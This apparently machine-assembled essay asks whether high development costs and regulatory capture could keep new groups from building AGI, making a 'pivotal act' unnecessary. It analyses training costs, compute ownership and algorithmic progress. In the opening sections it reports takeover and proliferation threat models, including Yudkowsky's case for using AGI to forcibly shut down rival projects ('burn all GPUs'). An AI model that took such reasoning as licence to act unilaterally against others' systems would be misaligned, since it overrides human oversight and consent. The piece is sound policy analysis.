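# Could High Costs and Regulatory Capture Stop New Groups from Building AGI Once It Exists?

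## What is the claim, and what is it an answer to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about what should happen after one of these companies succeeds. Much of the disagreement is about proliferation, the growth in the number of companies, governments and smaller groups able to build or run AGI. If AGI is dangerous in careless hands, a developer who builds a safe one has solved only part of the problem, because the next developer may be less careful.

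Some writers conclude that the first developer of a safe AGI must use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, a step they call a pivotal act. A rival view is that nobody would need to do this, because developing AGI might stay so expensive, and the companies already doing it might shape regulation so far in their own favour, that newcomers could not follow. Economists call the first obstacle a barrier to entry, meaning anything that makes it harder or more expensive for a newcomer to start than for an incumbent to continue. They call the second regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Both usually count as market defects, but on the rival view they might save lives by keeping newcomers from building an unsafe AGI.

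### The argument for a pivotal act

The best-known case for a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Part of the list concerns developers other than the first, and its reasoning comes down to five premises:

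1. A sufficiently powerful AGI will kill everyone unless its developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the ends its makers intend. A failure at that level leaves nobody to try again.
2. Other developers reach the same capability within months or a few years of the first.
3. Weaker and weaker actors then become able to build AGI with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms.
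4. At least one of all these actors will be careless.
5. Only an act that uses powerful AI can stop them.

So whoever has AGI while only one or a few actors have it must carry out that act before more actors get it.

Yudkowsky considers two ways out and rejects both. The first is for all the powerful developers to agree not to build AGI. He thinks this would only postpone the deadline, which disappears only if progress in hardware and software stops completely worldwide. The second is for the careful developers to build something too weak to do harm. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research, a lab at the company now called Meta, from destroying the world six months later.

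His time figures vary. He writes that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. Elsewhere he puts a rival laboratory six months behind and an open-source collaboration a year behind, and he says a pivotal act is meant to prevent somebody else from destroying the world "in six months or three years". He doesn't derive any of these numbers, and his argument depends little on them. A ten-year gap would give the first developer more time but wouldn't change the rest of the reasoning, as long as AGI kept getting easier to build in the meantime.

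The least obvious of the five premises is that only powerful AI can stop the other projects. Yudkowsky argues for it by elimination. If an AI weak enough to be harmless could stop every other project, people could already do the same without AI. They cannot, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to stop. An act that works must therefore rely on a system that can do things its makers could not have worked out themselves, and such a system is dangerous to run. Andrew Critch, a critic of the plan, quotes the passage from Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and calls it correct, though Critch would prefer many acts by many institutions to a single one.

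Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run AI systems. He does not propose doing this, because tiny machines would have to hunt down every GPU in an enormously complicated open environment, and aligning an AI to do that would be needlessly hard. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside what people will discuss in polite politics, and using one he does not favour lets him talk about the subject without defending a real plan. Burning all GPUs also takes slightly more power than the minimum that would suffice, so a reader can test any scheme for safe AI by asking whether the resulting system could do something that demanding. He argues that many schemes fail because the AI would be too weak, or strong enough but no longer easy to align.

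Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) restates the problem for a world in which alignment proves solvable. Developers would then probably build AGIs that follow the orders of whoever controls them. Without a pivotal act, these AGIs would proliferate, and each owner would have a reason to strike first. Several rivals with obedient AGIs would be enough to cause the problem, even if no developer were careless.

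### Two meanings of the term

"Pivotal act" also has a much wider meaning than stopping rivals. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same timescale. Researchers first used "pivotal" for both kinds of event, but by late 2021 they reserved it for the good ones, those that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

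The entry's list of candidates includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences and using a limited AI to copy human researchers into software and run them at great speed. Fifty researchers running 10,000 times faster than normal would do a century of work on alignment in less than four days. The list excludes curing cancer because that would not change the danger from AI.

The entry explains the difference with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. Someone keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that slows the dealing by 1% does not matter on this scale, but a joker that permanently keeps any ace from appearing does, whether or not it is good. A barrier that only delays newcomers resembles the card that slows the dealing, while one that permanently excluded them would be closer to the joker, except that the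 incumbents would still be drawing cards.

Arbital classes a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal act. Under the broad definition, a strong enough barrier might therefore nearly count as a pivotal act itself, and asking whether it could replace one would make little sense. The dispute over newcomers needs a narrower definition, in which a pivotal act is a single decisive use of powerful AI that stops others from building an AI that would destroy the world. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) describes much the same idea, a plan to use AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects.

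Yudkowsky's own institute has since put its effort into politics. MIRI (2024) reported that in 2023 it had begun to seek an agreement among major governments to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Such a treaty, like a pivotal act, would require somebody to deliberately stop the spread of AGI. The view that high costs and captured regulation would stop it is unusual because nobody has to intend that result. The barrier would be a by-product of companies spending heavily and lobbying for themselves.

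### The claim that newcomers could not follow

An early form of this view appeared in 2022 in the comments on another of Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to that post, summarizes the post's starting point as the view that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and no one has a strategy that could plausibly work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that policy had a better than even chance of working if people tried it seriously, because big companies have a lot to lose from breaking the law and are few enough for inspectors to track.

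A sceptic asked what the law would prohibit. An office that approved programs before anyone ran them would need staff who could tell AGI code from other code. A ban that lawyers enforced afterwards would mostly catch people who worked in public. If one country regulated AGI, the companies might move to another.

The reply to the sceptic contains an early version of the claim. The commenter wrote that if an AGI project costs more than $1 billion and needs a particular company culture, fewer than 20 Western firms might be able to attempt one. Those firms compete directly. Each would want to keep the regulatory process from becoming too onerous and to police its competitors heavily, since a rival that broke the rules would gain an unfair advantage. A regulator would have fewer firms to oversee than financial regulators do, and each firm would take fewer actions.

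The sceptic agreed that regulation looks more promising the more expensive AGI is, and thought that a limit on computing power would work better than a legal definition of AGI. But AGI would have to require that much computing power, and regulators would have to take seriously the other ways of assembling it. Governments could build secret supercomputers, and volunteers could pool their home computers, as they do for protein research in the Folding@home project. The proponent conceded that no regulator will ever reach a secret government supercomputer, so the only hope there is a government worried enough to restrain itself. Pooled home computers remain an open problem, though a smaller one the more computing power AGI takes. The approach also depends on luck, because it fails if AGI turns out to need less than $100 million of computing power. The commenter thought that policy will probably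 not help much if as many actors can build AGI as can run a hedge fund.

The proponent in this exchange wanted a government regulator at the centre and expected high costs to make its work easier. Nobody in the exchange said that costs and self-interest would make a pivotal act unnecessary. The full claim goes further, since it has the incumbents' money and influence shutting out everyone else more or less unprompted. It also combines two motives that can conflict. A company that wants light rules should lobby for different laws from a company that wants newcomers kept out, because a light rule that applies to everyone is light for newcomers too. It becomes a barrier only when it burdens newcomers more, for instance by requiring a licence that incumbents already hold, or by imposing a fixed compliance cost that a company with billions in revenue can easily afford.

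The claim fits one criticism of the idea of pivotal acts. In another forum discussion, a critic objected that the term leads people to look for heroic deeds, while most of the safety of a complex system, such as a nuclear power plant, comes from layered defences and interventions at many points. The critic recommended looking for forces that promote safety, such as market incentives. High costs and self-interested lobbying would be such forces. A defender of the term replied that AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes, and that humanity will die unless it uses some novel technology to prevent proliferation.

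Someone who holds the full claim can agree with Yudkowsky that AGI is dangerous and that some builders would be careless, but disagrees with him about how far AGI would spread. On this view, a few rivals may catch up within months, but no one else follows, because actors with less money or less political influence never build AGI. An act that uses powerful AI would then be unnecessary too.

Yudkowsky's argument by elimination is somewhat weaker against this claim. He asks anyone who proposes a modest act why people don't do it now. A defender of the claim can answer that nobody has to act, because chip prices and lobbying by incumbents are already having an effect. I don't see how a defender can give that answer without also accepting a test.

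A barrier that does not depend on AGI should be visible before AGI arrives, in what developers spend, how quickly others catch up, and what laws governments pass.

### Who has to stay out, and of what

Whether the spread of AGI stops depends on who is trying to build it. The first developer's existing rivals already have their own chips, staff and lobbyists, so a barrier to newcomers would not keep them out. Yudkowsky's six-month figure is about such a rival, so even a perfect barrier to newcomers would not affect that part of his argument.

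Rich newcomers, such as a large company that enters the field only after AGI exists, can raise a billion dollars if the reward looks big enough. A hostile licensing regime might stop them even if the cost would not. States can also afford it, and they write their own laws. The estimate of fewer than 20 firms covered only the Western world, and a company that captures its regulator in Washington gains no control over another country's military programme.

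By contrast, high costs exclude small groups, such as university laboratories, criminal organisations and open-source collaborations, more reliably than any law could, but only while costs stay high. Once costs fall, small groups become the hardest builders to police because there are so many of them.

It also matters whether these builders are trying to match the frontier, meaning the most capable systems that exist at a given time, or to build a comparable system, meaning one that can do what the first AGI could do when it appeared. Matching the frontier may get more expensive every year as the leaders improve, while building a comparable system gets cheaper because the capabilities it needs are fixed. Rising costs at the frontier are therefore weak evidence that AGI will not spread. The fixed target matters most for the argument about pivotal acts, because if the first AGI could have destroyed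 the world, a comparable system built ten years later could too, unless the world had built defences in the meantime.

Suppose the first AGI costs *C*, the cost of a comparable system falls by a factor of *f* each year, and an actor has a fixed budget *B*. The price alone keeps that actor out for *T* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*f*) years. The table applies this formula to an actor with $100 million, the sum below which the LessWrong commenter expected regulation to fail. The two rates of decline are only illustrations.

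| Cost of the first AGI | Years of protection if the cost halves each year | Years of protection if the cost falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| $100 billion | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the starting cost, so a first AGI that costs a hundred times as much adds only four to seven years. A high starting price can keep out poorly funded groups for a while, but to keep them out indefinitely, either the cost has to stop falling or the law has to bar them.

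High costs and regulatory capture could therefore replace a pivotal act only if they stopped every actor capable of building a comparable system, including foreign states and secret programmes, because Yudkowsky's conclusion holds if even one careless builder succeeds. They would also have to keep working as costs fell.

The barrier would also have to last, and how long depends on what people do with the time. A defender of the term's strict usage pointed out that a six-year delay is enough for someone whose second plan secures a good outcome within six years. Without such a plan, the barrier has to last until alignment is solved, and nobody knows how long that will take.

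Finally, the existing developers would have to be safe themselves, because keeping newcomers out would not stop one of them from building an AGI it cannot control.

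## What does it cost to develop a frontier AI system?

Estimates of the cost of a frontier AI system depend on how much of the work they include. The lowest count only the final training run, the weeks or months in which a developer's chips adjust the parameters of the model it will release. Before that run, the developer pays for experiments, training data and models it never releases. It also pays its researchers, and someone has to pay for building the data centres. A newcomer could skip some of these costs but not others, so the amount it would need to spend depends on how the total is divided among them.

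### The final training run

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

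Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million on Nvidia H100 or H800 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Both chips have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, though the H800 has slower memory and connections. At 25% utilisation, each chip completes about 2.47 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run needs about 404 billion chip-seconds, or 112 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 52,000 chips running continuously.

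Denain and Wu use a range of 15% to 35% for utilisation in the main stage of training and $1.50 to $3.00 for the price. The run costs about $120 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and about $560 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. Utilisation is even lower in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and its successes guide further training, because the chips spend much of that stage generating these attempts.

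Frontier training runs have become more expensive every year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. That cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), and the paper projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate of 3.5-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost grows more slowly than the compute because each dollar buys more computing power every year.

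If the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold per year, a developer that spent $225 million on one would have to spend about $2.8 billion two years later to stay at the frontier. The trend is least certain for the newest models because the leading companies have published little about their training compute since early 2025.

### Experiments, unreleased models and staff

Before the final run, a developer tests ideas in many smaller runs. It also uses existing models to write training material, called synthetic data, and trains some models that it never releases. All of this uses the same kind of chips as the final run.

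Developers rarely disclose how they divide their computing budget, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their spending on research and development (R&D) compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those totals with the cost of each company's released models. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the company had published too little, and converted it into dollars with the formula above. Because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. To account for uncertainty in utilisation, price and missing FLOP counts, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for each. The figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

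| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar these companies spent on a final training run, they spent three to nine dollars on computing for other R&D. The pattern holds for one company at the frontier and two much smaller ones behind it, though three companies are a small sample.

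MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other companies, not the servers Z.ai owns. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending measured here.

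Staff are the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues worked out the full development cost of four older models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Researchers' pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 67%, and energy only 2% to 6%. Staff may now take a smaller share. Epoch AI's figures, compiled from the companies' listing documents, put staff at about 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half. Those expenses include the cost of serving customers, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the older ones.

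### Why being first costs more than the final run

Applying these proportions to the $225 million run gives a rough cost for the whole project. If the final run took 9.6% of R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI, compute would cost about $2.3 billion in total. With MiniMax's share, it would cost about $1 billion. Adding staff at the proportions Cottier and colleagues found raises the OpenAI-based estimate to between $3.3 billion and $4.6 billion. Even a project built around this fairly modest run could therefore cost more than the $1 billion the LessWrong commenter assumed for AGI.

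The first developer has to spend this money without knowing which ideas will work at scale, so it also pays for the failures. Denain and Wu point out that a later developer that knows what worked could replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. The cost of experiments is therefore a much weaker barrier than its size suggests, but the cost of the final run and its chips is harder to avoid.

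The calculation also assumes a single training run of a chosen size. Nobody knows how much training compute the first AGI will need, and the company that builds it will probably have spent years near the frontier, paying for several generations of weaker models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, including compute for serving its users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

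### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed financial accounts of any frontier developer in order to sell shares to the public in November 2026. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That was about three times as much as in 2024.

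Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

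Customers now pay for most of this cost. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $17.0 billion in revenue and $17.5 billion in operating expenses (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A newcomer without customers would have to fund its research entirely with investors' money. It would not need to match the whole budget, though, because a group that only wants to build a system doesn't have to run it for millions of people.

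A newcomer might also pay more for the same computing. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, and it said in its amended prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that such compute costs "significantly" more than compute under its multi-year deals. A developer has to commit to buying for years to get the lower price. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with some agreements lasting as long as 20 years. It owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. These commitments cover future growth and serving customers as well as research, so they are a poor measure of what one system costs, but they give incumbents a claim on chips and buildings that do not exist yet.

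### The data centres

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, typically costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. In a related model, Epoch AI spreads the purchase over the life of the equipment and gets about $8.5 billion a year. That figure depends mostly on how quickly the servers wear out or become obsolete. If they had to be replaced after only three years, it would be about $13 billion. The hourly price a developer pays to rent chips already includes most of this cost, so adding the data centre to the compute bill would count it twice.

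The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. It has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. The leading sites of mid-2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Larger sites are under construction. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and Microsoft's Fairwater will probably cost more than $100 billion by the time it is complete.

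Even a well-funded group would need about two years to build a gigawatt data centre. Among those that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. If the trend held, frontier training compute would grow about 25-fold in two years, which makes the frontier very hard to reach for a newcomer starting from nothing. A comparable system is a fixed target, though. If training it took 10^26 FLOP, the 52,000 chips in the example would be about 3.5% of Colossus 2. A group could rent that many without building anything, if someone was willing to rent them out.

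### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, including rented compute, the five best-equipped frontier developers used at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip.

| Developer | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
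| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together, the five developers had AI chips equal to about 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of around 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were in operation and the five had about half. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

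On the one-quarter assumption, roughly 10 million H100-equivalents lay outside the five leading developers, about 25 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Some of that capacity is used to train and run smaller developers' models. Much of it is used for other work, such as choosing which posts and ads people see on social media, or generating images. The owners could let a newcomer use some of these chips if it paid enough. Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI compute, could also shift more of theirs to frontier research at any time.

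The leaders' share of the world's compute is probably rising. Demand from OpenAI and Anthropic has already helped push up the price of renting a chip by about 30% in 2026. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A newcomer could then find that most chips were under contract to its competitors. But the leaders could not grow that fast for long, because once they used most of the world's chips, their compute could grow only as fast as total production. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

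### Who can pay

The big technology companies can afford a frontier project. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their actual spending in the first quarter at $156.1 billion, or about $1.7 billion a day. A company of this kind that waited until AGI existed to start its own project could do so without borrowing, although several of them now spend about as much as their businesses bring in.

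Start-ups have reached the same scale by raising money from investors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

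Lenders have also been willing to finance hardware before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the rent repaying the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest tranche backed by Broadcom but asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without its backing, partly because that debt is repaid last.

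Broadcom took on this risk because it earns more when developers deploy more of these chips. A chip supplier would have the same motive to back a newcomer, so incumbents cannot rely on high prices alone to keep competitors out. The newcomer would still have to convince the supplier and the lenders that it could pay. That may be difficult if it has to compete with established developers that have large revenues, or easy if AGI has just proved extremely profitable.

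Few individuals could pay for a gigawatt data centre, but a single billionaire could pay for a $225 million training run on rented chips. The very richest can do much more by attracting other investors. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025.

A large state could afford $38 billion, but governments have mostly left this kind of spending to companies. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, most of which are privately owned. Electricity or other countries' controls on chip sales could limit a state more than money would. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI demand would equal about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom, which leaves the United States and China best placed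 to build on that scale. Japan, France and the United Kingdom could still power a few gigawatt-scale sites. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs far less power. Its 52,000 H100-equivalents would draw less than 60 megawatts at the ratio of power to computing capacity in OpenAI's data centres.

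## How fast does the cost of matching an existing system fall?

Training an AI model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of test photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. The cost fell nearly fourfold a year for the image classifier and a little more than threefold a year for the language model.

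Two trends lower these costs. Chips provide more computing power per dollar over time, which engineers call improving price-performance. Researchers also find better methods and data, so they can train equally capable models with less compute. This second trend is usually called algorithmic progress, though much of it may come from the data.

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.41-fold a year. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for the ImageNet classifier every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a 3.6-fold fall in cost a year, close to the fall in the classifier's price.

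### Why the frontier gets more expensive anyway

Pilz and colleagues describe the process with two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ is the price-performance of the hardware. That budget produces a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is the efficiency of the algorithms. Performance therefore depends on investment as follows:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

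Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the largest investors as much as anyone.

The largest investors also raise their spending, so they pull further ahead even as their old models become cheap to match. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a middling estimate. A developer with a constant budget can buy 1.41 times as much compute each year and use it six times as efficiently, so its effective compute grows 8.5-fold. If a leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, the trend for frontier language models since 2020, its effective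 compute grows 30-fold.

If the smaller developer starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, it reaches the leader's original level after about 13 months. By then the leader has about 39 times the smaller developer's effective compute, up from ten times at the start. The growing gap matters to a company that sells AI, but it does not keep the smaller developer from building a system comparable to the leader's original one.

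Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of large investors and then spread. The leaders' advantage could still give some protection, because a company with a stronger model might find and repair weaknesses in software before anyone with a weaker model could exploit them. In other fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model does not help the defender enough.

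The leaders' advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them barely improves accuracy, and small developers can match the best. Even then, leaders may keep their customers through economies of scale or because people prefer a service others already use, but that would not stop a newcomer who wants to build a system without selling it.

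### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Chip prices are public, but algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Researchers need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date, and developers often keep the compute figure secret.

The usual historical estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. This estimate is from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, as summarized in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They exclude later training stages, where developers have since made large gains.

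Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. They first had to compare models from different years, which is difficult because new models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, or standard test. They collected 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and placed all the models and benchmarks on a single scale with this formula:

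score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

They then related capability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average *k* across the three families was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor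 of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on which model family is used. Estimated progress is fivefold a year using the original Llama models, fourfold using Llama 2, and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

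They did exclude distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. A distilled model's compute total omits the compute used to train the stronger model, so including distilled models would distort a study of how compute produces capability. But the exclusion probably makes sixfold an underestimate of how fast a newcomer's costs fall, because a newcomer would copy from a stronger model if it could, and would not have to pay for that model's training.

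MIRI's technical governance team measured this kind of catching up directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. The team took a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It drew a line through these models to see how fast the required compute fell, then repeated this for other scores. On the median line, the required compute falls 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. A weighted average of the lines gives a fall of nearly 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months.

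The analysis also compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. This is only one pair, and both models were unusually efficient for their time. Overall, MIRI's analysis estimates about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

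### The dispute over the highest estimate

The lines for individual scores give rates from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and a critic on LessWrong argued that results this erratic made the method unreliable. The critic also attributed most of the 60-fold figure to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both companies were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. An inefficient model is easy to match with less compute, so the compute requirement appears to fall steeply.

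Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3. It scored in the same range with much less estimated compute. Nobody had improved algorithms that much in a week, so Grok 3 is a clear example of a wasteful model. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with wasteful models and with efficient ones, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The author reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B or Grok 3. The weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result. But the critic still thought that the drop was significant and that the method probably overstated progress. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models can score higher without being more useful.

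The author and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. The author predicted that the compute needed to match one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. The critic also agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up with an existing system.

The first AGI might be wasteful too, because a company racing to finish first has good reason to use extra compute instead of waiting for a more efficient method. If so, the cost of a comparable system would fall unusually fast in the first year or two, as others removed the waste.

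In Epoch AI's review of the literature, estimates of progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of the statistical models behind them assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could lower one estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. A simple comparison also gives a low figure, two- to fivefold a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The review's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

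The lower figures probably understate how fast a newcomer's costs would fall, because they exclude distillation or later training, which it could use to catch up. The higher figures may be too high, because they rely more on benchmarks that developers may have trained their models for. A sixfold to twentyfold fall each year seems most likely, and threefold is a reasonable cautious assumption.

### What Anthropic disclosed

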